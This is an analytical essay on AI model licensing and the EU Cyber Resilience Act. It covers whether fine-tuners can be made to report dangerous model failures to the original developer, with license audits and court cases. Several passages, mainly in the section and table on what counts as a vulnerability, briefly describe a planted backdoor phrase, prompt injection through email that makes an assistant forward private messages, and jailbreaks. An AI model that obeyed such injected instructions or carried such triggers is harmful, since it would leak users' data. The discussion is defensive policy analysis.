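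The fourth premise is the hardest to turn into a license. A lawyer can check whether a company released its source code, but has no comparable way to check whether a model is safe. One commenter doubted that the principles could be both useful and clear enough for a lawyer to judge whether an employer was obeying them. Vendrov and Kozak suggest combining broad principles with specific enforceable clauses, and letting a committee or an automated test decide whether a project complies. A clause requiring licensees to send the developer a reproducible description of any dangerous failure they find would be one of the easier ones to define, though the proposal isn't mainly about reporting.

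Another commenter disputed the fifth premise, arguing that large companies avoid GPL software and write their own replacements, and that the biggest AI companies have the data and engineers to do the same with models. Vendrov and Kozak replied that the comparison is too pessimistic. The GPL can prevent a company from selling closed software, while most safety terms would add only a small overhead. Companies also accept copyleft when the work is valuable enough, as they do with the Linux kernel. But a company that already trains its own models needs much less from outsiders than a router maker needs from Linux, so the license would probably bind the hospital firm long before it bound a leading AI developer.

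Vendrov and Kozak also want the license to change as people invent better safety measures. The GPL's optional "or any later version" wording lets a recipient choose newer terms. Vendrov and Kozak consider a stricter rule, applying the latest version to everyone, but concede it might make adoption impractical. The complaints about NVIDIA's power to change its license suggest this worry is justified.

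The GPL's ban on added restrictions limits the second and third premises. A safety license that had to cover every combined work couldn't include GPL code, because the GPL forbids the safety terms. It could include code and models under MIT or Apache 2.0, which make up most of what is available, so the conflict would slow the license's adoption but not stop it. Two rival safety licenses would be a bigger problem, because if each required the whole combined work to carry its own terms, nobody could distribute a model that merged work from both.

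### When sharing a fix reveals the failure

Share-alike licenses can also expose a vulnerability before other copies of the model are fixed. Suppose the hospital firm discovers that a particular phrase makes its model explain how to poison a patient without detection. It trains the model to refuse and ships the new version. If the license requires the firm to release the training examples, which contain the phrase, anyone who gets them can use it on every uncorrected copy of the base model. The original developer may not yet know there is a problem.

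Sharing only the weights makes an attack harder because an attacker can't read the phrase in them, but the attacker could still give both versions the same prompts and look for answers that changed. Excluding datasets, as the Fair AI license does, therefore offers some protection to people who haven't updated, but it also withholds the examples from the developer, who needs them most.

The warfarin error doesn't need this secrecy, so a license could treat the two failures differently. For the dangerous phrase, the license could let the firm ship a fix immediately and withhold the revealing examples for, say, ninety days, if the firm sent them privately to the original developer at once.

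This approach would add a reporting duty to a copyleft license, but only for firms that wanted to delay releasing their source. The castaway in Debian's "desert island" test, who cannot send changes back to the developer, could avoid the duty by immediately giving the source to friends on the island.

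## Whether model licenses are obeyed and can be enforced

A reporting duty or share-alike clause works only if the license reaches the fine-tuner, binds them and gives them a reason to comply. Nobody has audited compliance with a reporting duty, since Ai2's is the only one known in a model license and no completed reports seem to be public. But researchers have audited much lighter duties, such as keeping a copyright notice, and found that people often neglect even those.

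### How many models carry restrictive terms

Of the 500 popular models that Chae and colleagues examined, 61.4% had permissive licenses and 15% had no explicit license. Only 21.2% had an acceptable use policy. That figure excludes Alibaba's usage policy for its Qwen models, because neither the models' documentation nor their licenses mention it. Counting that policy would have nearly doubled the figure, since Qwen models made up 19.2% of the sample, but a downloader who never sees a policy has probably not agreed to it.

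Restrictive terms look even rarer when models are weighted by downloads. In *Economies of Open Intelligence*, Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) studied the most-downloaded models of each week since 2020. In 2025, models with an acceptable use policy accounted for 9.7% of these downloads, and models with no documented license accounted for 31.2%.

### Terms that disappear downstream

Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, compared the licenses of models with those of the software that uses them. They took about 9,100 models with more than 20 likes on Hugging Face, searched GitHub for Python files that named one of them, and kept only the files that ran the model. This gave 362,424 links between a model and a project. In 35.5% of these links, the project's license conflicted with the model's, nearly always because the model had restrictive terms and the project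 had a permissive license. Licenses written for AI models, such as RAILs and Meta's Llama licenses, accounted for about 85% of the conflicts.

Some of the 35.5% of projects counted as conflicts may not have broken a license, because a program that uses a model often contains only the model's name, and whoever runs the program downloads the weights separately. The programmer can put an MIT license on the program without claiming to relicense the model. Jewitt and colleagues still count this as a conflict because many model licenses require applications to pass on the original terms. Their result also depends heavily on which licenses they treat as compatible. The share of conflicts fell to 3.2% when they used a European Commission compatibility table designed for ordinary software, but that table ignores the use restrictions in model licenses and so undercounts conflicts.

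*Don't Trust the Label* (Jewitt, Li and colleagues, 2026), a later audit by the same research group, found a similar pattern. It reports that the label of an AI-specific license was kept in only 4.2% of the steps from a model to an application. StarCoder, a code-writing model whose license forbids certain uses, had 321 downstream applications with a known license, and 314 of them dropped its label. These are also counts of labels on programs, so the same caution applies.

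People who publish fine-tuned models are closer to the hospital firm's position, because they usually distribute an altered form of the original weights. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) compares licenses in 320,065 pairs of parent and derived models, drawn from data on 1.86 million models. The license differed in 15% of the pairs, or about 48,000. The paper then looks for the order of licenses that best fits these changes, and about 84% of them run from a license earlier in this order to a later one. The Gemma, Llama and RAIL licenses mostly come early, while Apache 2.0, the GPL and several Creative Commons licenses come late.

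Of the derived models, 85% kept their parent's license, which looks much better than the GitHub result. But most licensed models have permissive licenses, and developers give up nothing by keeping an Apache label, so the overall rate doesn't show how often derived models keep restrictive licenses. Some license changes are also legal. A fine-tuner may put stricter terms on a version of an Apache model, and a developer may relax its own license after others have copied the old label, as NVIDIA did with some Nemotron models.

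Laufer and colleagues suggest that pressure toward openness outweighs developers' fear of legal action. Carelessness would produce much the same pattern if people who don't read licenses tend to pick a familiar one. Derived models' documentation is about half as long as their parents', and about 30% of derived models have documentation labeled as automatically generated. A developer reading this documentation to learn about changes would often find nothing.

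### Notices that were never there

Permissive licenses require people to keep the license text and copyright notice with each copy. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) checked whether datasets, models and applications labeled MIT, Apache 2.0 or BSD contained both.

| | Number checked | Full license text | Copyright notice | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
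| Datasets on Hugging Face | 1,015 | 3.5% | 3.0% | 2.3% |
| Models on Hugging Face | 4,077 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 3.2% |
| Applications on GitHub | 16,408 | 91.9% | 76.4% | 74.2% |

Major organizations did no better. The audit looked at 462 permissively labeled models and datasets from 15 verified organizations with large followings, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, and only 7 of the 462 had both. Twelve of the 15 organizations had not included a full license text with any of their audited models or datasets.

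These organizations may not have broken a license, because MIT and Apache 2.0 put duties on the people who receive a work, and an owner may publish its own model however it likes. But if the owner includes no notice, a fine-tuner who wants to comply has none to preserve. Even when a model came with complete paperwork, only 121 of 2,104 links to applications (5.75%) preserved its notice.

The audit could trace only models linked to declared training data, and training data is declared for just 7.1% of the models on Hugging Face. Its search for license files also missed about 6% of the relevant text in a validation test. Neither problem could explain a gap as large as 3.2% versus 74.2%.

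Website design probably explains much of that gap. Programmers on GitHub expect to find a file called LICENSE, while Hugging Face treats the license mainly as a label on the model's page. A label works reasonably well for a well-known license, but a new license with a reporting clause would probably appear as "other", and the next user would have to find and read the text to learn about the reporting duty.

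### What a wrong label proves

Suppose someone fine-tunes a Llama model and uploads the result with an Apache 2.0 label, and the hospital firm downloads it. The label cannot give the firm rights that the uploader never had. If Meta owns copyright in the weights, its terms still apply, and the firm could infringe without knowing it. If Meta has no copyright, the firm can probably ignore those terms because it never agreed to them.

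The label alone doesn't show which of these is true, or that anyone has broken a use restriction, since the firm may never use the model in a forbidden way. The owner may also have given the uploader separate permission that outsiders can't see.

It does show that the next user received the wrong information, which undermines a reporting clause more than a use restriction. People can obey a ban on building weapons without having read it, but they are unlikely to send failure reports to a particular developer unless they know the license requires it.

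### Does copyright cover model weights?

Henderson and Lemley give two reasons why US copyright probably doesn't cover weights. Copyright requires a human author, and an automated process sets the weights. Copyright also doesn't protect a work's purely functional parts, and weights are instructions for turning inputs into outputs.

A developer could answer that people choose the training data, the model's design and the training settings. This is a reasonable argument for calling the model a human achievement, but a weaker one for copyright, because copyright protects expression and nobody who selects a training set decides the value of any particular weight.

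The developer might instead claim copyright in something else that comes with the model. Henderson and Lemley consider several possibilities:

- The weights may contain memorized passages of training text. But other people usually own that text, and AI companies tend to argue in court that memorization is rare.
- The developer may own some of the training data and call the weights a database of it, a theory they consider tenuous.
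- The software that runs the model is probably protected. But users can usually run the same weights with other software.

McCabe (2026), in *Shadow Derivatives*, likewise describes weights as neither expressive works nor inventions. Chae and colleagues agree that protection is unlikely but note that there is no settled precedent. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* treats the law on redistributing models as fairly settled in licensors' favor, because models function like other software components and courts have enforced open-source conditions. But the cases it cites concern ordinary software, so they don't answer the objection that weights are different.

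The answer may also vary by country. British law has protected some computer-generated works with no human author since 1988, but nobody seems to have tested whether this protection covers model weights.

*Jacobsen v. Katzer*, the model-train case, doesn't help settle whether copyright covers model weights, because its enforceable conditions applied to source code, which copyright plainly covers. If copyright doesn't cover weights, the developer can enforce a condition on copying them only through a contract. The hospital firm may be better protected than the developer, because its pharmacists wrote the corrected answers themselves.

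### When a download creates a contract

US courts generally enforce online terms when a user clicks a button to accept them, but are more skeptical when a website merely links to its terms. Chae and colleagues cite *Nguyen v. Barnes & Noble* (2014), in which an appeals court refused to hold a customer to terms linked from the bookseller's pages, because the site did nothing else to draw attention to them or ask for agreement.

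The hospital firm's obligations would therefore depend on how it got the model.

| How the firm gets the model | Has it agreed to report failures? |
|---|---|
| It clicks "I accept" on the developer's page | Very probably |
| It downloads the model from an open page that includes the license file | Uncertain, but more likely if it read the file |
| It downloads someone else's copy without the license | Probably not |
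| It receives the model from a supplier | Only if the supplier's contract includes the duty |

A company's later conduct can also count as agreement. In *Artifex v. Hancom* (2017), a federal court in California let a contract claim over the GPL proceed against a company that had signed nothing but had publicly stated that it used the software under that license. A firm that writes "licensed under the developer's terms" on its website might similarly find it hard to deny later that it agreed to those terms.

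A contract claim can still fail because federal copyright law overrides, or "preempts", state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright. A contract that forbids copying uncopyrighted weights looks much like a private copyright, and Henderson and Lemley warn that some appeals courts have become more willing to reject such claims. Other courts follow *ProCD v. Zeidenberg* (1996), which enforced a license that came in the box with a product, reasoning that a contract between two parties is not equivalent to copyright.

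A duty to report failures should survive this objection better than a ban on copying. Copyright gives nobody a right to receive failure reports, so a contract that creates one doesn't duplicate copyright. The duty fits poorly as a copyright condition under the World of Warcraft ruling, so a drafter who wants reports should write it as a clear promise and make people click to accept it.

### What a missed report could cost

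If the duty is only a promise, a firm that breaks it might owe almost nothing in ordinary damages. The developer could avoid this by fixing a sum in the contract, say $10,000 for each serious failure that a licensee knowingly hides. Courts are relatively willing to accept such clauses when losses are hard to measure, but they refuse to enforce a sum that is really a punishment. The developer could also ask a court to order the firm to hand over the report, or it could terminate the license. Termination would be a serious threat if copyright protects the weights, but otherwise the firm might be able to keep using them.

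Copyright remedies would be stronger. US courts can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone willfully infringes, without proof of loss, but generally only if the owner registered the work in time. The Copyright Office doesn't register works that have no human author, so a developer might have trouble registering a model. European courts have also been strict about open-source conditions, though the two examples here concern software rather than models. *Don't Trust the Label* cites a Court of Milan decision that a company that ignored the terms of an old BSD license lost the license retroactively, which made its earlier sales infringing. In *Entr'Ouvert v. Orange* (2024), a French appeals court awarded substantial damages for breaches of the GPL.

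Even a large penalty deters little if the firm expects to escape it. In the earlier example about testing, disclosing an error confidentially cost the firm $20,000. If the developer has a 1% chance of discovering an unreported error, the penalty must exceed $2 million for reporting to be cheaper than staying silent. A court would probably not enforce a penalty that large against someone who downloaded a free model.

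### Stockfish v. ChessBase

The closest court case about a neural network under a copyleft license involved Stockfish, a leading chess program licensed under version 3 of the GPL. Stockfish combines ordinary code, which searches through possible moves, with a small neural network that evaluates positions. In 2021 the German company ChessBase began selling Fat Fritz 2, which consisted largely of Stockfish's code with a different network.

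Stockfish's developers accused ChessBase of hiding the program's origin from customers and failing to tell them about their rights under the GPL. The developers' early demands led to a recall of the Fat Fritz 2 DVD. They then declared ChessBase's license terminated, and sued in Munich in July 2021 when the company kept distributing Stockfish code.

The parties settled in November 2022. ChessBase agreed to appoint an officer responsible for free-software compliance and to stop distributing products containing Stockfish for a year, after which it would regain its license. A small group of volunteers forced a company to take a product off sale by terminating its license. This worked because ChessBase needed the code and copyright clearly covered it.

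The case settled without a court deciding whether ChessBase's new network was part of a modified version of Stockfish, or whether the GPL would have applied if ChessBase had used only a network from Stockfish and written its own code. The second question is more relevant to model licenses because that situation is much closer to fine-tuning an open-weight model. The settlement also did not require ChessBase to send improvements back to the Stockfish project.

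### Software Freedom Conservancy v. Vizio

The Software Freedom Conservancy's case against the television maker Vizio concerns who can enforce a duty to share source code. The Conservancy bought several Vizio televisions that ran Linux and other copyleft software, asked for the source code, and decided that what Vizio supplied was incomplete. In October 2021 it sued in California as a buyer of the televisions, without relying on any copyright, and asked the court to order Vizio to hand over the source rather than pay damages.

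Vizio moved the case to federal court, arguing that it was really a copyright dispute. In May 2022 the federal judge sent it back, because a right to receive source code is a contractual right that copyright law doesn't provide. This reasoning would help a developer with a contractual right to receive failure reports.

In December 2023 the state judge denied Vizio's request to decide the case in its favor without a trial. This left the Conservancy free to argue that the GPL was meant to benefit buyers, which would let a buyer enforce a contract between other people. In December 2025 the judge tentatively found a direct contract between the two sides, because Vizio had offered the source code and the Conservancy had accepted by requesting it. Later that month the judge ruled for Vizio on a separate point: the licenses did not require it to let owners install modified software with the television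 still fully working. The case had no final judgment by the end of 2025.

If courts accept the Conservancy's theory, people other than copyright owners will be able to enforce sharing duties. That would strengthen share-alike clauses, since any hospital that bought a modified model could demand its source. It would strengthen a reporting clause less, because the original developer could already enforce that clause as a party to the contract. A hospital could enforce it only by showing that the parties meant it to benefit hospitals.

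### Disputes over model licenses

Model developers have rarely gone to court over their licenses. At the end of 2024, Henderson and Lemley knew of no developer that had sued to enforce its terms on responsible use, even though people had used image models to make sexual images of others without consent. San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of websites that offered such images, but did so to seek penalties under California's business law rather than to enforce a model license.

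The most prominent alleged violation of Llama's license involved the Chinese military. Reuters reported in November 2024 that researchers, some at a People's Liberation Army institute, had described a military chatbot built on an early Llama model. Meta called the use unauthorized. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites the allegation as evidence that license terms are difficult to enforce. To enforce its license, Meta would have needed a court with jurisdiction over the researchers and some way to make them stop. Terminating the license would not by itself have removed the weights from their computers.

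Outsiders learned of the project because the researchers had published a paper about it. The paper described how they had modified Meta's model, so Meta got this information from people who were allegedly violating its license. If they hadn't published it, outsiders might not have known about the project.

Moonshot's license requires very large commercial products to display the name of its model prominently. Cursor did not do this when it launched Composer 2, which uses the model, but Moonshot called the use authorized. The dispute therefore ended without a court having to decide whether the naming requirement was enforceable.

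Huawei faced a similar accusation in July 2025. An anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI compared the weights of Huawei's Pangu Pro model with those of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B and argued that their statistical patterns were too similar to be a coincidence. Huawei denied building Pangu on another company's model and said it had followed the license requirements for the open-source code it used. The group could make the comparison because Huawei had published the weights.

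### A failure that nobody reports

In all these disputes, somebody found evidence in a product or a publication. A chess program contains code that its original developers can recognize, and the owner of a television can find out which software it runs. Even when a model is behind an interface, its responses may reveal its origin. An unreported failure leaves no such evidence. If the hospital firm discovers the warfarin error and tells nobody, its product looks the same as one from a firm that never noticed it.

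Jewitt and colleagues found more than 136,000 public GitHub projects that used a Hugging Face model, and a developer could use the same method to list people who might owe it reports. But the list would omit private projects, and public code rarely shows what its writers found in testing. McDuff, Korjakow and colleagues (2025) point out in *New Tools are Needed for Tracking Adherence to AI Model Behavioral Use* that code scanning is better at finding where people use a model than how they use it. They suggest that fingerprints in models and watermarks in their output could help. Both could help trace a model to its source, but neither would record what a user, such as a pharmacist, had noticed.

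A developer could test public fine-tuned versions itself. If a version answered the warfarin question correctly and the base model did not, the developer would learn about the error without a report, but it would first have to think of asking about warfarin. It still couldn't prove that the fine-tuner had known about the error, since training on better medical data might have fixed it without anyone noticing.

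Requiring people to accept terms before they download a model gives the developer evidence of agreement and, as with Ai2's form for Dolma, a way to contact them. But Longpre and colleagues found that such gated models accounted for only about 3.6% of downloads in 2025. People also often get models from intermediaries, and three groups that repackage models into more convenient formats accounted for over 22% of recent downloads. Unless those groups impose the same requirement, the developer never learns who downloaded the repackaged copies.

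Websites that host models can remove a copy much faster than a court can order its removal. Chae and colleagues propose that these sites also delist or restrict models linked to repeated misuse. In 2023, Meta sent copyright notices to GitHub to have unofficial copies of the first Llama model removed. According to Henderson and Lemley, Meta gave up as copies spread and people began to contest the notices. Under US law, an owner that wants to keep a contested copy offline generally has to sue, and Meta would then have had to defend its claim to own copyright in the weights.

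Removing a model from a hosting site works best when the violation is visible on the model's page, such as a missing license or an obviously forbidden use. The host has no similar way to see when a fine-tuner has kept a failure secret. It also can't remove the hospital firm's model, because the firm keeps that model on its own servers. Removing a public model whose maker had failed to report a fix could take the fix offline too.

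A license duty to preserve a feature is easier to police than a duty to report information. California's AI Transparency Act requires certain AI companies to make their licensees preserve a system's ability to mark its output as AI-generated. A company that learns a licensee has removed this ability must revoke the license within 96 hours. Anyone with access to the system can check whether it still marks its output, but no comparable test shows whether a model's owner has reported everything they know.

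Hidden failures sometimes come out, for example when an employee talks or a patient sues and obtains the firm's test records. A developer's license could also give it the right to inspect those records, just as sellers of business software often reserve the right to check how many copies a customer uses. But reading months of clinical tests, some of which may contain confidential patient information, is much harder than counting copies, and few firms would accept such inspections for a model that has free alternatives.

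A developer could at least estimate how many firms stay silent. Suppose it already knows that its model makes an error about warfarin, and 200 firms that have accepted its terms sell the model to hospitals. If six of them report the error, the developer knows that the other 194 either missed it, fixed it unknowingly or kept quiet. It can't tell which firms did what, so it has no one to penalize, but it has good reason to write to all 194 and ask.

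## The EU Cyber Resilience Act: upstream reporting required by law

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires companies that find a security flaw in someone else's component to report it to whoever makes or maintains that component, and to share any fix they have built. A license, by contrast, binds only people who accept it or need its permission, and its owner has to enforce it. For ordinary software, the Act comes much closer than the GPL to bringing fixes back to the original developer, which people credit copyleft with doing. It is uncertain how far the Act covers AI models, and it probably doesn't cover the warfarin error at all.

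### What Article 13(6) requires

The Act sets security rules for hardware and software that companies supply commercially in the EU and that can connect to a device or network. Most of its duties fall on the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops a product, or has it developed, and markets it under their own name. The manufacturer can be based anywhere, and the product can be free of charge.

The text of Article 13, reproduced in the European Union's *Obligations of manufacturers* (2024), sets out the upstream duty in its sixth paragraph. A manufacturer that finds a vulnerability in a component of its product, including an open-source component, must:

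1. report the vulnerability to the person or entity that makes or maintains the component;
2. deal with the vulnerability in its own product;
3. share "the relevant code or documentation" with that person or entity, if it has developed a modification that addresses the vulnerability.

Suppose a router company finds that attackers can crash its routers through a fault in the kernel's network code. Under the GPL, it can fix the fault, ship the new version and offer its customers the source. Article 13(6) also requires it to report the fault to the kernel's maintainers and send them the fix, but doesn't say within how many days.

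The duty begins on December 11, 2027. Products already on the market by then are exempt until somebody substantially modifies them. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's summary of the official guidance, explains that later downloads of the same software version don't count as new products. A program launched in November 2027 could therefore stay exempt for years if it received only minor updates.

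A manufacturer that breaks Article 13 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 2.5% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum would be €50 million.

A separate duty, in Article 14, has applied since September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product must warn a national computer security team and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, within 24 hours. It must send more detail within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or workaround. These reports go to authorities, not to the component's maker. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, if a component has a vulnerability that nobody has exploited in the manufacturer's own product, Article 14 doesn't require a report, but from December 2027 the manufacturer will still have to report it to the component's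 maker.

Anyone else may notify the same authorities voluntarily. The authorities must keep the information confidential, and if attackers are already exploiting the vulnerability, the national team must tell the manufacturer. The Act therefore provides a confidential recipient, whereas Technical Pursuit's license offered only a public post as a fallback if the licensor had disappeared.

### How the Commission interprets the duty

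The European Commission published guidance on the Act on July 27, 2026. It isn't legally binding, but Lewis Silkin (2026), another law firm, expects national authorities to follow it. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final version clarifies upstream reporting in three ways:

- If the maintainer has its own process for receiving vulnerability reports, the manufacturer should use it, particularly where early disclosure of an unfixed vulnerability would increase the risk.
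- The manufacturer doesn't have to report a vulnerability if it can confirm that the maintainer already knows about it.
- It doesn't have to report if the component no longer has a maintainer, or if it no longer relies on the original maintainer for new versions or security fixes.

A firm that follows the maintainer's process avoids the risk, present in share-alike licenses, that it might have to reveal an attack along with its fix. The exemption for known vulnerabilities spares maintainers from reading duplicate reports, but it also keeps a model developer from seeing how many fine-tuners run into the same problem.

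The exemption for manufacturers that no longer rely on the maintainer could excuse many fine-tuners. A firm that fine-tunes a model once and keeps that version for five years doesn't depend on the developer, so it would have no duty to report and no other reason to. The duty would still cover firms that move to each new base model, but they already have some reason to report because they depend on the developer.

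It's also unclear when a model has a maintainer. Many developers upload a model once and never change it. Huehn, in *Answers to questions about upstreaming patches*, thinks a software project that has been inactive for years would fall under the exemption. But a developer who has abandoned one model's page may still want reports to use in building the next model, and Article 13(6) covers whoever made the component as well as whoever maintains it.

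An earlier draft, the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026), is more detailed. It limits the duty to vulnerabilities in the component itself, in the version the manufacturer uses. If a vulnerability arises only because the manufacturer combined the component with other code, the draft doesn't require a report, but encourages one when the combination has revealed something about the component. A fine-tuner would have to test the unmodified base model to make the same distinction.

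The draft also leaves maintainers free to reject a fix, and the Act doesn't necessarily require them to act on a report. The *CRA Readiness Guide for Maintainers and Developers*, from the open-source security group OpenSSF, explains that a component's legal status doesn't change just because a manufacturer builds it into a product. If a developer releases an open-source model without making money from it, companies that use the model may have to send reports that the developer can ignore.

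### Permission to use the fix

Article 13(6) requires a company to deliver its fix but doesn't mention permission to use it. In *Upstreaming patches and the Cyber Resilience Act*, Huehn recalls a room full of lawyers debating the edge cases of this duty, and asks whether a company must license its fix at all and, if so, under which license.

In its draft, the Commission advises manufacturers to share a fix for an open-source component in a way that fits the component's license, either under the same license or under one that lets the maintainer release the fix under the maintainer's own license. The maintainer would then receive the fix and the right to use it. But this is advice about how to comply, and a company could argue that the Act requires it only to hand over the code.

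The advice also covers only free and open-source components, which leaves out models under terms such as Meta's Llama licenses. A feedback clause like NVIDIA's would let Meta use a fix it receives without asking, but the Llama 4 license has no such clause, so Meta could still need permission.

For a model, it's unclear what the manufacturer would have to share. An adapter is machine-readable, but it's a set of numbers rather than code in the usual sense, and the corrected answers used to train it are data. A manufacturer that wanted to protect both could send a written description of how it had trained the model and argue that this was the relevant documentation. If the developer had already released a fix and the manufacturer added a filter instead, the draft suggests the manufacturer wouldn't have to share the filter.

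### Is a downloaded model a component?

The hospital firm's dosing product is probably outside the Act. The Act excludes products covered by the EU's medical device rules, and software that recommends doses for individual patients usually counts as a medical device. Suppose the firm also sells an assistant, built on the same base model, that summarizes email for hospital administrators. The assistant runs on each hospital's own computers and has no medical purpose, so the Act applies to it.

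The firm has to report upstream only if the base model is a "component", which the Act defines as software or hardware intended for integration into an electronic information system. Software is the part of such a system that "consists of computer code". In the Commission's draft, computer code generally means either instructions that a processor executes directly or instructions that a person writes in a programming language. A file of weights is neither, and *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* also distinguishes weights from source code.

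There are also good arguments that the Act covers models. A downloaded model usually includes some ordinary code or needs code to run, and the combination does nothing useful without its weights. The Act also has an article on high-risk AI systems, so its drafters clearly expected some products to contain AI. The law firm CMS assumes that the Act covers models. In its view, a business that builds a model into its own product is a manufacturer, and fine-tuning is a strong sign that somebody has substantially modified a product.

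Henderson and Lemley argue against copyright in weights on the ground that weights are functional instructions. If that is right, weights look more like computer code, and developers also have a better claim to receive reports about them.

Whether weights count as a component matters more for upstream reporting than for the rest of the Act. The firm must handle vulnerabilities in its whole product either way, but if weights aren't a component, it could do so without telling the model's developer. Orrick notes that the Commission may publish further guidance on how the Act overlaps with the EU AI Act, which could settle the question.

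### Which failures are vulnerabilities?

The Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness or flaw in a product "that can be exploited by a cyber threat". It takes its definition of "cyber threat" from an earlier EU law, and that definition includes any potential circumstance, event or action that could harm information systems, their users or other people. The table applies these definitions to several ways a model can fail, assuming that the model is a component.

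| Failure | Is it a vulnerability? | Must the firm report it upstream? |
|---|---|---|
| The model's file runs malicious code when someone loads it | Yes | Yes |
| A secret phrase, planted in the base model, makes it reveal confidential text | Very probably | Very probably |
| An email contains hidden instructions, and the assistant obeys them and forwards private messages | Probably | Uncertain, because the fault may lie in how the firm connected the model |
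| A user tricks the model into explaining how to make a poison | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| The model gives an honest user dangerous advice about warfarin | Probably not | Probably not |

Malicious code is the easiest case because it is an ordinary security problem. CMS reports that security researchers found about 100 models on a large hosting site that ran such code when loaded. The duty to report upstream would do little good, though, if the component's maintainer is the attacker.

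The email case is an example of prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions in text that it should only read. CMS considers this usually to be a fault in how a company integrates a commercial model, and the Commission's draft doesn't require companies to report integration faults upstream. But some models resist such instructions better than others, so the developer could still learn from the report. *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), a paper about AI agents that look for vulnerabilities, calls it "a real question" whether prompt injection fits the Act's obligations, but doesn't try to answer it.

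A jailbreak tricks a model into giving an answer that its developer trained it to refuse. It fits the definition because somebody deliberately exploits a weakness and the result could harm other people. The Act's link to the AI Act also supports this reading. A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can count as meeting the cybersecurity rules in Article 15 of the AI Act. Those rules cover attacks specific to AI, such as poisoned training data and inputs designed to make a model fail. *Large Language Models as a (Bad) Security Norm* (2025) interprets them as requiring protection against all such attacks where appropriate. It would be odd for compliance with the Cyber Resilience Act to satisfy those rules if the Act ignored these attacks.

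However, a jailbreak may not compromise anyone's computer or data. The Act's definition of a severe incident concerns malicious code and damage to the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or functions. A person who extracts a poison recipe from a model on their own laptop has not introduced malicious code or done any such damage. A manufacturer could reasonably argue that the Act covers product security, and that harmful answers from a model are a different kind of safety problem.

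The warfarin error is even harder to fit under Article 13(6), because the pharmacist asks a normal question and gets a bad answer without anyone exploiting anything. The definition of "cyber threat" includes events as well as attacks, but it would take a very loose reading to call an ordinary question an event that exploits a weakness. Article 13(6) would therefore bring developers reports of some security failures, but few reports of errors that only a specialist would notice.

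### Models that users never install

Like the GPL, the Act has a gap for hosted software. Under the final guidance, as quoted by Lewis Silkin, software that runs remotely and "is merely accessed by the user" isn't a product for that reason alone. But the Act does cover remote processing that a product needs to work, if the product's manufacturer designed the software or was responsible for its design.

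| How hospitals use the email assistant | Does the Act cover it? |
|---|---|
| They install it, with the model, on their own computers | Yes |
| They install an app that sends each email to a model on the firm's server | Yes, including the firm's software on the server |
| They open a web page, and the model runs on the firm's server | No |
| A hospital fine-tunes the model for its own staff | Probably not, because it doesn't supply the result to anyone |

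The makers of two assistants with the same model and flaw could therefore have different legal duties because one offers an app and the other a web page. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025) also excludes standalone cloud services that a product's manufacturer wasn't responsible for designing. If the firm's app relied on another company's hosted model, the firm might not have to report the flaw to that company. This gap does less harm, because a company that hosts its own model can look for problems itself.

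### The AI Act: documents downstream, incidents to authorities

The EU's AI Act regulates models directly, but it mainly requires information to flow downstream. Developers of general-purpose models must give documentation to companies that build on them, so that those companies understand what the models can and can't do. A developer that releases its model under a free and open-source license is exempt from this duty unless the model poses "systemic risk", a category meant for the most capable models. Under the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code that developers can follow to show compliance, signatories answer downstream companies' requests for further information within 14 days, but those companies don't have to provide any information in return.

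The AI Act's rules on serious incidents require some reporting upstream, but not as far as the base model's developer. If a high-risk AI system seriously harms someone, the organization using it must immediately inform the company that supplied it, which then reports to national authorities. For the warfarin error, the hospital would tell the firm, and the firm would tell the authorities, partly under the separate rules for medical devices. Neither set of rules seems to require the firm to tell the base model's developer. An incident also counts as serious only if it causes actual harm, so an error that a pharmacist caught in testing wouldn't qualify. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 or later.

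Developers of models with systemic risk have to report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Under the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, the first report is due within two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Signatories also commit to making it easier for people who modify or build on their models to report incidents, either to the developer or to the authorities. The code doesn't require fine-tuners to report anything, and it binds only the developers that have signed it. Meta declined to sign when the code came out in 2025.

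A fine-tuner can become a model developer under the AI Act, but only by modifying the model very heavily. The Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest a threshold of one third of the computing power used to train the original model. Training compute for a given model is roughly proportional to the amount of text, so fine-tuning on 1.5 million tokens would use about a ten-millionth of the compute of an original training run on 15 trillion. Nearly all fine-tuners are far below the threshold. Even a firm above it would have duties toward its own customers and the authorities, not toward the original developer.

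### Regulating fine-tuners directly

Williams, Schuett and Anderljung's paper on downstream developers considers whether governments should regulate them more directly. Fine-tuners can add dangerous abilities to a model or remove its safeguards, which can defeat rules that apply only to the original developer. But downstream developers are a large, varied and fast-growing group, so direct rules could be hard to enforce and could discourage useful work.

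The paper compares direct rules with two alternatives. Governments could require original developers to reduce the risks of modification, for example by limiting which modifications people can make. They could also rely on softer measures, such as voluntary guidance or clearer rules about who must pay for harm. Williams and colleagues expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and think direct rules may also be justified where fine-tuners could still raise the risk to an unacceptable level.

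Limiting modifications works badly for open-weight models because the developer no longer controls the copies. It would also reduce the number of specialists who find errors like the one with warfarin. A reporting duty would be a lighter form of direct regulation. A legislature could copy Article 13(6) and replace "vulnerability" with "dangerous failure that someone else can reproduce". Applying the duty only to companies that market a product would leave out most of the hobbyists and researchers who make enforcement difficult. The duty would still cover the hospital firm, provided the new law didn't exclude medical devices, as the Act does.

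### Law or license?

| | Article 13(6) | A reporting clause in a model license |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to report | Manufacturers that supply products in the EU | Anyone, anywhere, whom the license binds |
| Does it matter where the firm got its copy? | No | Often |
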